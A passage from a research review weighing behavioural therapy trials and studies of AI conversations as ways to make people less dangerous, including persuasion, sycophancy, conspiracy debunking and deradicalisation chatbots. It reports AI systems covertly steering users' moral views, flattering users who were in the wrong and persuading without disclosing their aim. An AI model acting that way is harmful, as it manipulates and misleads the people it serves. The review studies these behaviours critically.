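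A more recent trial of a related programme also had mixed results. Abdul-Razzak, Domash and colleagues (2025), in *Longer-term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention*, evaluated six months of CBT and intensive mentoring for young people in Chicago at high risk of arrest. Of those offered a place, 62 per cent took it up. Over 24 months, those offered a place were 18 per cent less likely to be arrested at all, but the total number of arrests did not change. Those who were still arrested must therefore have been arrested more often, on average, than those arrested in the control group. Perhaps the programme helped young people on the edge of crime and did little for those most deeply involved. Preventing catastrophe would depend more on changing the people most likely to do serious harm.

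### Ten years in Liberia

In Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, the worst offenders changed the most. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) report on 999 men, aged 25 on average, who were involved in crime and violence. A lottery assigned each man to eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy groups of 20 met three times a week for three or four hours, and most of the men who led them were former fighters or criminals.

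The researchers combined seven kinds of antisocial behaviour, including theft, drug selling, fighting and carrying a weapon, into one score. The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations, and a negative number means less antisocial behaviour.

| | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy alone | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash alone | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
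| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

After ten years, men in the control group reported an average of 1.8 thefts or robberies in the previous two weeks. Men who received therapy, with or without cash, reported about half as many. Nearly all the improvement in the overall score came from the quarter of men who were most antisocial at the start. Their scores fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy alone and by 1.25 with therapy and cash, while the other men's scores hardly changed.

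Blattman and colleagues asked scholars who had cited the one-year results to predict the ten-year ones. Few of the 30 who replied expected this outcome, and almost all thought therapy alone would have no effect by then. The whole programme, including the cash, cost $530 per man. If the effect on theft was steady between surveys, when no data were collected, the programme prevented at least 200 crimes per man for less than $3 each.

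The result for therapy with cash is more secure than the result for therapy alone. Therapy alone had a large effect at first, almost none after a year and a large one again after ten years, though the ten-year effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Blattman and colleagues suspect that the one-year result was a poor guide to the longer-term effect. The ten-year result is also harder to interpret because 103 of the men had died, including slightly more than expected in the therapy-only group. The excess may well be due to chance, but if the most violent men in that group died, the therapy would appear more effective than it was.

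All these figures also rely on the men's own reports, because Liberia has no official data on crime or arrests. At the one-year survey, Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know a sample of the men, then judged whether they had told the truth about theft, gambling, marijuana and homelessness. They found no sign that men who had received therapy concealed more than the others, but they checked only the one-year answers, not the later ones.

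### Different conduct without different principles

Becoming a Man spends little time on right and wrong. In the first exercise, one boy holds a ball and another has 30 seconds to get it from him. Almost all the boys try force. The counsellor then points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the boy who held it usually says he would have handed it over.

Heller and colleagues think exercises like this work by making boys react less automatically. In a violent neighbourhood, a boy who always backs down may become a target, so he learns to resist any challenge without thinking. The habit gets him into trouble when he treats a teacher's request to sit down as a challenge. The programme teaches him to stop and work out what kind of situation he is in. It doesn't tell him never to fight, and counsellors say that some boys stand up for themselves more often as a result of the programme.

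To test this explanation, the researchers had some boys from the second trial play a game. Each boy received $10 and then heard over a walkie-talkie that a partner had taken $6 of it. The partner was actually a researcher reading from a script. The boy could then take money back. Boys in the control group took 1.1 seconds on average to decide. The programme increased that time by about 86 per cent, to roughly two seconds, but did not reduce the amount the boys took. When the researchers made everyone wait 30 seconds first, the difference in decision time shrank by more than half, as the explanation predicts.

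This fits the theory, but it is one small experiment. When the University of Chicago Crime Lab surveyed boys about how automatically they reacted, it found no clear effect of the programme. Questionnaires may be a poor way to detect a habit that people don't notice in themselves.

Besides teaching self-control, the therapy in Monrovia encouraged men to see themselves as ordinary members of society instead of outcasts, and to dress and behave accordingly. A changed self-image might explain why the effect lasted so long, but the evidence for this is weak. Blattman and colleagues found no clear change in the men's identity and values, which they measured partly by asking about attitudes to crime. Ten years later, however, men who had received both therapy and cash thought better of themselves and were more patient, including in games played for real money.

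Moral judgement and conduct can evidently change separately. Ethics professors hold different moral opinions from their colleagues but seem to behave in much the same way, and the men in Monrovia behaved differently from the control group with no measurable change in their values. The interventions that changed conduct all targeted a choice that people faced repeatedly, such as what to have for lunch or how to respond to an insult. The violence programmes also had people rehearse the choice. Most of the drug and meditation studies measured something further from daily life, and few of their effects have held up.

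This suggests that an adviser might make people less dangerous without first settling what is right. But these programmes seem to succeed mostly by preventing harm that people do in haste. A staff member at the Chicago detention centre told Heller and colleagues that a fifth of the residents would hurt people if released. The others, he said, would not be there "if I could give you back just 10 minutes of your lives". The same training could help a president who has to decide quickly whether a radar warning is real, but it would probably do little to stop an attack that takes years to prepare.

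In Liberia, the most violent men improved most, which is a reason not to give up on dangerous people altogether. But many of those men were stealing and selling drugs to get by, and had good reasons to want a different life. A person who believes that humanity ought to die may have no such reason. Even if a programme worked as well on would-be mass killers as the best of these trials did on young offenders, about half of them would remain a threat.

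### What software could copy

In *Scope Challenges to Social Impact*, Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues distinguish between scale, which is how many people a programme can reach, and scope, which is how large a share of the decisions affecting each person's life it can change. Chatbots already have scale. A single conversation about ethics has very little scope, but people have their phones with them nearly all day, so an AI adviser on a phone could in principle be available for many more decisions than a weekly counsellor.

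Some parts of these programmes look easy for a chatbot to copy. Becoming a Man teaches boys to separate what happened from what they assumed by asking what a camera would have seen. A chatbot can ask anyone the same question, and can help them replay a quarrel or practise a difficult conversation. Teaching these skills does not seem to require an expert. Counsellors in Chicago worked from a manual and did not need training in psychology, and Liberia had no counselling psychologists when its programme began.

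The detention centre sessions are the most encouraging precedent for software. Ordinary staff ran them, explaining more than they demonstrated and using no sports or physical exercises. However, the residents couldn't leave, and they earned rewards for applying what they had learned.

Money may be the part of the programme that software can most easily replace. Most of the small businesses that men in Monrovia started with their grants had failed within a year, and cash alone did not reduce antisocial behaviour. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the grant kept men fed, housed and decently dressed for a few months while they practised their new habits. If so, cheaper forms of reinforcement, such as occasional booster sessions, might work as well. A chatbot could provide those sessions for years at almost no cost, but it could not provide the food, housing and clothes that the grant paid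 for.

It is harder to say how much the results depended on other people. The ball exercise only works because a real boy admits that he would have given up the ball. If a chatbot said so, that would not be evidence of what the boys at school would do. A former fighter who now lives differently shows the men in his group that change is possible. Heller and colleagues found no sign that support from a caring adult explained the results in Chicago, but that conclusion relies on surveys that fewer than half of the boys answered. None of these trials tested the exercises without a human leader, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain without one.

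These programmes also had to get people to attend. The men in Monrovia were offered between 72 and 96 hours of group sessions, and two-thirds attended most of them. Their group leaders also visited them at home or at work on the days between sessions. The Chicago programme offered boys places without first asking whether they were interested, and about half never came, even though each session got them out of a lesson. An app that required as much time from people with no particular wish to change would probably lose most of them in the first week.

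## What conversation with AI does to moral judgement and conduct

Far more people will chat with an AI for five minutes than would spend 90 hours on a moral-improvement app. Researchers have tested conversations that short, and some of the effects are surprisingly large. They are also easy to misread, because most of these experiments used a system instructed to push people in a chosen direction, and several measured only what people said afterwards.

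### Pushing moral ratings up and down

Yue Teng and colleagues ran the experiment in which a chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach while trying to change its user's ratings. Their paper, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, reports on 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated eight mildly immoral events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four of the events with the persuasive chatbot. After rating each of the other four, they chatted with a different bot about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every event again straight after the chat, and 47 of them rated the events again about two weeks later. The table gives the average ratings of those 47.

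| | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Low ratings rose by 1.25 points and high ratings fell by 0.5, and neither change had reversed two weeks later. However, because the chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ones down, regression to the mean could have produced some of this change. Suppose a student's rating of an event varies between 3 and 7 from day to day, and she gives it a 3 on the first day. The chatbot will try to raise her rating, but her next one would probably be higher anyway. The average for the unrelated chats does not show this drift, because low ratings that rise cancel out high ratings that fall.

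Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the events in the unrelated chats into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Five minutes later, neither group's ratings had changed significantly, but the ratings the chatbot targeted had, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, though, the high ratings in the unrelated chats also fell, as expected from regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's influence lasted, because the ratings it had lowered stayed roughly level during that time. But the gap between those ratings and the other high ratings was closing, so some of the change at two weeks would have happened without the chatbot. The paper also describes the effects as growing stronger over time, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly.

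Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, except when their rating was exactly 5. People who think about a case for five minutes may notice considerations on the other side and become more moderate even if nobody pushes them. Comparing the chatbot with a chat about cats and dogs cannot rule this out. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the same events without pushing people either way, or one that tried to make strict people stricter.

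The participants also said how severely they would punish the wrongdoer, which is a little closer to conduct. These answers changed much less consistently. People who came to see an act as less wrong did not want a significantly lighter punishment for it, immediately or two weeks later.

### Teaching principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by choosing the direction at random. They instructed a rule-based version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to hold that some acts are wrong however much good they do, and an outcome-based version to favour whatever would produce the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

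Counting how often people accept a harmful act does not show why they accept it. Someone who would kill one person to save five may care a great deal about saving lives, or may not much mind killing. The researchers therefore used ten dilemmas in which the harm does more good than bad and ten in which a similar harm does not. The method assumes a person lets the outcome decide with probability *U*, and that when she does not, she rejects the harm simply because it is harmful with probability *D*. She then rejects a proportion *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* of the harms that do too little good, but only (1 − *U*)*D* of those that do more good than bad. The difference between these proportions is *U*, so if she rejects 90 per cent of the first kind and 60 per cent of the second, *U* is 0.3 and *D* is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. A person who accepts harm whether or not it helps anyone scores low on both.

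Each version moved people towards its own principles. On a standardised scale, the average inclination to reject harm as wrong in itself rose from −0.23 to 0.60 among people who talked to the rule-based version, and average concern for outcomes rose from −0.24 to 0.60 among those who talked to the outcome-based version. Two weeks later, people had kept roughly three-quarters of the change, with averages of 0.37 and 0.44 respectively.

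Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments and were not just going along with the AI. That may be right, but the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their earlier conclusions. The first experiment also had no group without AI. Still, the two versions of the AI pushed participants in different directions, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the conversations had an effect. That difference was still clear at two weeks.

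The second experiment did include a group without AI, and tested whether the change would spread to subjects nobody had discussed. After working through the dilemmas, 274 Americans said how much they agreed with 11 new policies and whether they would vote for them. The outcome-based version made people more concerned with outcomes but did not detectably change their support for any policy, perhaps because people disagree about what a policy's outcomes would be.

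The rule-based version had a broader effect. By strengthening people's inclination to reject harm, it reduced their agreement with ten of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all of them. On a seven-point scale, agreement fell by 0.31 points for torturing terrorists, 0.44 for compulsory vaccination and 0.22 for enforced quarantine. The policies have little in common politically, since they also included the death penalty, a right to abortion and gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are anxious not to do wrong prefer to leave things as they are, because supporting a new policy feels like taking part in any harm it does.

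These estimates are less certain than the changes in the dilemma scores. They cover only the part of the effect that passed through the inclination to reject harm, and the rule-based version also made people less concerned with outcomes. But they show how hard it may be to predict whether a moral change will reduce catastrophic risk. If voters became more reluctant to harm others and turned against torture, many people would call that an improvement, but the voters would be less safe in a pandemic if the same reluctance made them oppose quarantine.

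### Whether people listen to a machine about morals

People often say they don't want AI to make moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) summarises research in which people doubted that AI could understand the details of a moral problem, and were especially wary when the stakes were high. Yet they may still take its advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) cites experiments in which people followed ethical advice from AI about as much as advice from a human, and felt they shared responsibility to the same degree.

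Moral recommendations from AI seem to influence people more when the AI explains them. In the experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), recommendations with an explanation swayed people about as much as social pressure from other people did, while those without one had less influence. Interviews suggested that participants had used the AI's principles in their own thinking.

This is good news for designers who want an adviser to persuade by argument rather than authority. But social pressure can make people agree with a group that is plainly wrong, and the paper also cites evidence that people feel uncomfortable disagreeing with a machine that seems to reason well. The two versions of GPT-4o argued for principles that opposed each other, and both persuaded people. An explanation makes advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is good.

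### From opinions to acts

None of these results shows that anyone behaved differently. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly, in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Most of them talked for about seven minutes with a recent AI model instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. The petitions were about subjects such as protecting trees, the treatment of pigs and, in the first experiment, the risk of nuclear war. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive messages from the campaign. A comparison group talked with AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

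The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which tested different persuasive techniques. In the first, people also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. But when they could raise money for it through the tedious task of clicking on the screen up to 100 times, the conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

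Participants also reported how strongly they supported each petition. If AI gets people to act by changing their minds, the kinds of conversation that change opinions most should also produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasive techniques in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

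Eight and 15 data points are few for estimating a correlation. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.18 from eight data points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so there could still be a fairly strong link. Comparing the techniques gives better evidence that opinions and acts respond to different things. Conversations full of facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions. In the first experiment, they shifted support for the petition almost three times as much as other persuasive conversations did, but produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, they raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight techniques. The most successful approach, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the techniques, which included helping people plan when and how they would act and getting them to commit in small steps.

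The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. This makes sense, because supporters had little room to change their opinion but may never have acted on it.

These results make it risky to draw conclusions about conduct from any study that measures only opinions, including those of Teng and Lyu and their colleagues. If a conversation makes people rate nepotism one point more immoral, we cannot tell whether they will promote fewer relatives. A conversation may also change what people do without changing their opinions, as seems to have happened with many of the petitions' supporters, and a study of opinions would not detect this. Comparing designs by their effect on opinions is just as uncertain, because a company that tested eight moral advisers and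 released the one that changed opinions most might have picked the one that improved behaviour least.

The finding's implications depend on the danger. Someone who already worries about nuclear war but has never contacted a politician needs only encouragement, which AI seems to be good at providing. But a person who wants to kill people has no neglected good intention for AI to help him act on. If he sympathises with a violent movement but has not yet acted, someone could use the same techniques to encourage him to commit violence.

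### Persuading people to give

Giving to charity is more clearly moral conduct than signing a petition, because the giver loses something and a stranger benefits. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers came from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and were paid £140 an hour plus prizes for the best performers. They and Claude each held text conversations with members of the public, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

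The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and its donors also gave more. People rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The typed format probably favoured the AI. In the same team's experiments on political opinions, AI beat debating champions when it could reply instantly and at length, but only matched them when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Canvassers might also do better in person than by typing.

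When the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. Effects on opinions lasted a little better. In the political experiments, AI had moved people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points of that remained five to ten months later. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The two-week results from Hong Kong and from Lyu and colleagues may therefore be a poor guide to the following year. Some conversations may have longer effects. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI dialogues weakened belief in conspiracy theories for two months.

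Caffier and colleagues tested short written appeals instead of conversations. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participants read six posts asking for donations and divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Posts written by AI raised more than posts written by people, but the absolute differences were small. The human writers were behavioural scientists in training in the first experiment and members of the public in the second, so neither group had much practice at raising money.

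The sums in all these experiments are tiny, and the money was a bonus that people had only just received. Giving up 21 pence of it is a much smaller sacrifice than those that would reduce catastrophic risk. It also matters that the effect disappeared. A single gift helps a charity whatever the donor does next, but if donors are no more generous a few months later, the AI has persuaded them to do one good thing without making them better people.

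When a single act is enough, such as a vote for a treaty, the conversation has to take place shortly before it. Restraint that must last for years would probably need repeated conversations, but none of these experiments tested whether repetition sustains the effect or makes people tire of the conversations.

### A partner that takes no side

The persuasive systems in these experiments were all content-directed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested something much closer to a process-directed tool. They asked 200 American adults to each advise three strangers, one after another, on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told each model to act as a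 "thinking partner" that helped people to reason and never recommended anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

After each piece of advice, participants filled in a values questionnaire, rating descriptions of people from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researchers combined the answers into a score that compared personal values, such as success and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. After talking to any of the three AI models, people's scores moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards the personal side than the scores of those who had only read the summary. The effect had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

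The shift is weak evidence that talking to chatbots makes people selfish. Most of it came from people attaching more importance to ambition and status, while their ratings of care for others hardly fell. Care for others fell in relative terms mainly because the score compares each value with the person's average for all of them, and that average had risen. The researchers also did not record whether people's advice favoured the personal or the social side, so nobody knows whether the shift affected it. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may come from spending more time on a dilemma about somebody's career or family.

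Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models absorbed an emphasis on personal achievement from the wealthy Western societies that shape them and passed it on to users. That would explain why three companies' products pushed users' values in the same direction, but the experiment did not test it. An AI can influence its user without taking a side, through the considerations it raises and the time it spends on each. Participants would have had trouble noticing this influence, because how much they liked or trusted the AI did not predict how far their values moved.

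The shift disappeared by the next task, but it was present while people were forming a judgement. Such a brief shift is probably harmless in most of life. However, if a minister talked through an ultimatum with a model that subtly emphasised status and winning, the shift could affect her decision even if her values returned to normal within hours.

The same fact could be an advantage, because a model that briefly drew her attention to the people on the other side might help her at the right time. Philosophers have proposed Socratic advisers to do something like this, but none of these experiments tested whether such an adviser improves people's conduct. The best evidence about conduct comes from systems instructed to persuade, and the most relevant evidence about neutral systems comes from a questionnaire.

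### Advice that flatters

Most chatbots are not instructed to improve anyone or to argue for a cause, but they tend towards sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a form in which the AI approves of the user's actions or character, which is harder to spot than agreement with a false statement. The AI can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if she writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a sycophantic reply tells her that she did what was right for her.

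In 2025 the researchers tested 11 models on requests for advice and found that they approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Some of the cases came from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models said on average 51 per cent of the time that the poster was not. The forum can be wrong, but it is hard to explain such a large disagreement, always in the user's favour, as independent judgement. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

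Cheng and colleagues then looked at how such answers affect people. In a live experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with AI over eight rounds. For half of them, the AI was instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable. Those people became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by about half a point. In an experiment with 804 people who imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, the effects were two to three times as large.

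However, the AI in the comparison group was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The half-point gap could therefore mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. No group had a balanced conversation or no conversation at all, so the experiment cannot show that people who consult a flattering chatbot end up worse than they would have been on their own. It does show that whether the AI approves or disapproves matters, and the researchers confirmed that their flattering version approved of people about as often as commercial models did.

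The result is partly encouraging for anyone hoping to use AI for moral improvement. People who talked to a critical chatbot about a real quarrel were more ready to make amends than people who talked to a flattering one. This may be partly because the critical chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view more often. But readiness to make amends is only an intention, and the petition experiments are a reason not to assume that the people with the strongest intentions were the ones who acted on them.

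Sycophancy is a particular problem for AI advisers that work from the user's own values. The scientist who has made an animal virus deadlier might tell her adviser that she believes in openness and is inclined to publish. A sycophantic model would praise her commitment and help her draft the paper. This would seem to respect her values, but she needs someone to ask who else might read the method. Political leaders already have trouble finding people who will tell them they are wrong, and a flattering chatbot would also agree with them.

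### Whether honest advice pays

Participants in both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher for quality and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to use the sycophantic AI again for similar questions. They also trusted it more, both morally and practically. Companies train their models partly on what users like, so this preference can make later models more sycophantic even if nobody intends it. A company that corrected the problem might lose users to a competitor that did not.

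Users are unlikely to correct this by looking for a more honest adviser, because they may believe the flattering one is already impartial. In their written comments, participants who had talked to the flattering AI called their adviser "objective" and "fair" about as often as those who had talked to the critical one.

The case against companies is weaker than these figures suggest. People in the experiment preferred flattery to an AI that condemned them whatever they had done, but they couldn't choose an adviser that agreed when they were right and was tactful when they were wrong, which they might have liked. The fundraising experiment also shows that people can enjoy a conversation that costs them money. Flattery can be bad for business too. Cheng and colleagues mention that one update to GPT-4o caused a public backlash because people found it too sycophantic. This gives companies a reason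 to remove flattery that users notice, but not flattery that they mistake for fairness.

A deeper difficulty is that much of the benefit of moral improvement goes to people other than the customer. If a chatbot persuades a man to apologise to his sister, she gains at least as much as he does, but he pays for the subscription. When the benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, nearly all of it goes to strangers and people not yet born. Users sometimes pay to hear unwelcome things, as people do with therapists and fitness trainers, but usually because they expect to be better off themselves.

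Organisations with a cause have a clearer motive to pay. A charity that can raise three times as much with AI as with canvassers will want to use it, and so will political parties and companies. Their money will mostly support content-directed tools, which will serve whichever causes can afford them. Tools that ask questions and leave the conclusion open have no such sponsor, so they may depend on public funding or on companies willing to give up some revenue.

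Cheng and colleagues want developers to judge models by their longer-term effects on people as well as by users' immediate satisfaction. That would help, but satisfaction is far easier to measure. A company can count how many users rate an answer highly or return the next day. To find out whether the man apologised to his sister, it would have to ask him weeks later, and preferably ask her too.

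## Whether AI can reach people drawn to mass violence

A person planning a massacre is unlikely to ask a chatbot for everyday moral advice. If conversation with AI can make him less dangerous, it may have to weaken the beliefs that make violence seem justified to him. Some of these beliefs are false. In 2020, a theory that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America (Uko, 2026, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*). An arsonist who learned that the masts were harmless would have lost his motive for burning them.

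Many psychologists doubted that facts could change such a person's mind. They thought that people adopted conspiracy theories to satisfy a need, such as certainty or control, and would ignore evidence against them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never heard a good enough counterargument. Committed believers often know more about their theory than anyone who argues with them, and believers differ in their reasons for accepting it. A language model knows a great deal about most theories and can respond to whichever reasons a person gives.

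### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the theory was to be true, and those who gave it more than 50 exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, over about eight minutes. The AI argued against the theory with some people and discussed something unrelated with the rest, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

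In the first of two experiments, the AI's arguments reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did. Afterwards, 27 per cent of the people it had argued with rated their theory below 50, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Average belief had not recovered two months later. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

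*Science*, which published the study, attached an expression of concern to it in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that stray rows had got into the public dataset. The researchers' corrected archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), updated in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers with complete data and still shows belief falling by about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The finding therefore looks sound, although the exact 2024 figures may change a little.

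Two later papers studied conspiracy theories more closely connected to violence. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, recruited 1,224 Americans who believed, for example, that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Gunmen have used theories like these to justify massacres. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran trials within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The table shows how many more points belief fell on a 100-point scale among people who argued with AI than among people who had an unrelated chat.

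| Subject of the theories | Believers in the trial | Extra fall in belief | What the trial measured about violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conspiracy | about 2,000 in two experiments | 16.8 and 12.3 | Nothing; it asked about joining protests |
| Jews | 1,224 | 13.1 | Nothing |
| Trump shooting | 472 | 7.0 | Nothing |
| Kirk shooting | 1,042 | 7.5 | Support for political violence |

Rabb and colleagues also told some people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without giving reasons. Arguing with AI reduced belief by 9 points more than this warning did, so people were responding to the arguments and not just to disapproval. Among the people who argued with AI, average belief fell from 82 to 67, and a month later it was still only 70. But belief had also fallen in the comparison group by then, and the researchers estimate that about half of the original effect remained. The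 conversations worked less well on the most antisemitic quarter of participants.

Any wider effect on people's thinking seems weak. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had argued with AI about it were less likely than others to suspect that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on what people believed about a mass shooting at a church a few weeks later. In 34 conversations in the Kirk trial, the AI wrongly insisted that nobody had murdered him.

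### From beliefs to violence

Only the Kirk trial asked about violence. Participants rated, for example, how far members of their own party would be justified in using violence to advance their political goals. The average rating was about 12 out of 100 both for people who had argued with AI and for people who had an unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues point out that support for violence was already so low that it had little room to fall.

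We also can't learn anything from a low average about the few people who might commit mass murder. If one person in a million would do so, a trial with 1,042 participants has about a one in a thousand chance of including one of them. No trial of this size could directly measure an effect on such people, however well designed.

A change of opinion also doesn't guarantee that people will treat their opponents better. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used AI to move Americans' views on immigration towards the middle of the scale. The AI succeeded, but no better than a page of text with the same arguments. None of the methods he tested changed how much of a dollar people would share with someone on the other side.

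These conversations may also be limited by their reliance on facts. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, and it resorted to tactics such as comparing the moon-landing theory to a thrilling book. Costello and colleagues conclude from variations like this that relevant facts are the main reason the dialogues succeed. Facts could dispel the belief that a phone mast spreads disease. They would do much less to change the mind of the radical environmentalist who wants humanity to disappear, because he may be right about how many species people have wiped out. His mistake is to think that this would justify killing everyone, and no trial has tested whether AI can talk people out of a conclusion like that.

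### Chatbots for former extremists

A few organisations have built chatbots for people involved in extremism. *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) describes two, including Aldous, made by the company Mythos Labs. In 2025, rehabilitation programmes in Indonesia and the Philippines offered Aldous to 52 former members of Islamic State and two other jihadist groups. They could talk to it through WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger about the resentments and emotions that had led them to join. Although they knew that programme staff could see everything they wrote, 80 per cent used it. One former Islamic State fighter said he chatted with it while resting, as he would with a friend.

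According to the company, 61 per cent of the former terrorists posed a lower risk after three months, and none posed a higher one. This is weak evidence that Aldous made them less dangerous. They were already in rehabilitation programmes, which might have produced the same improvement, and there was no comparison group like those in the Liberian and Chicago therapy trials. People who know that officials are reading their messages also have a reason to sound reformed. Aldous generates the risk assessments that staff use, and if the company based its figures on those, they aren't an independent measure of whether the tool worked.

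The other chatbot comes from CAPRI, a French centre that mainly helps families who fear that a relative is becoming radicalised. About 50 people use it each month, and around ten of them really need help. The chatbot gives information and refers people to educators and psychologists. No outcome data show whether it prevents violence, and the chatbot may never reach the relative.

Even a careful trial would have trouble showing that such a tool prevents terrorism, because convicted terrorists seldom reoffend. Champion cites a database of 629 people convicted of terrorism in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Only about 3 per cent committed another offence, and none of those offences was a terrorist act. At that rate, we would expect one or two new offences among 52 untreated people. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of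 detecting a drop in reoffending from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The two groups together would be almost five times the size of the database.

Rehabilitation programmes for convicted terrorists also reach only a small share of future attackers. Of 133 people who carried out jihadist attacks in Europe between 2014 and 2022, about 9 per cent already had a terrorism conviction.

There is even less evidence for tools aimed at people at an earlier stage. Blasiak (2026) writes in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* that chatbots remain largely untested in preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE). He and his colleagues interviewed practitioners and held workshops with them. The practitioners all wanted chatbots to lead people to human help, not replace it. They also warned against using chatbots covertly, since someone who discovers that the person he trusted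 is a machine may never ask for help again.

### Chatbots that agree with extremists

Most people drawn to violence will never use a chatbot designed to dissuade them, but they may well use an ordinary one. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested how ten widely available chatbots respond to extremism. They wrote messages expressing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, ranging from early curiosity to close to harmful action, and rated about 1,800 replies.

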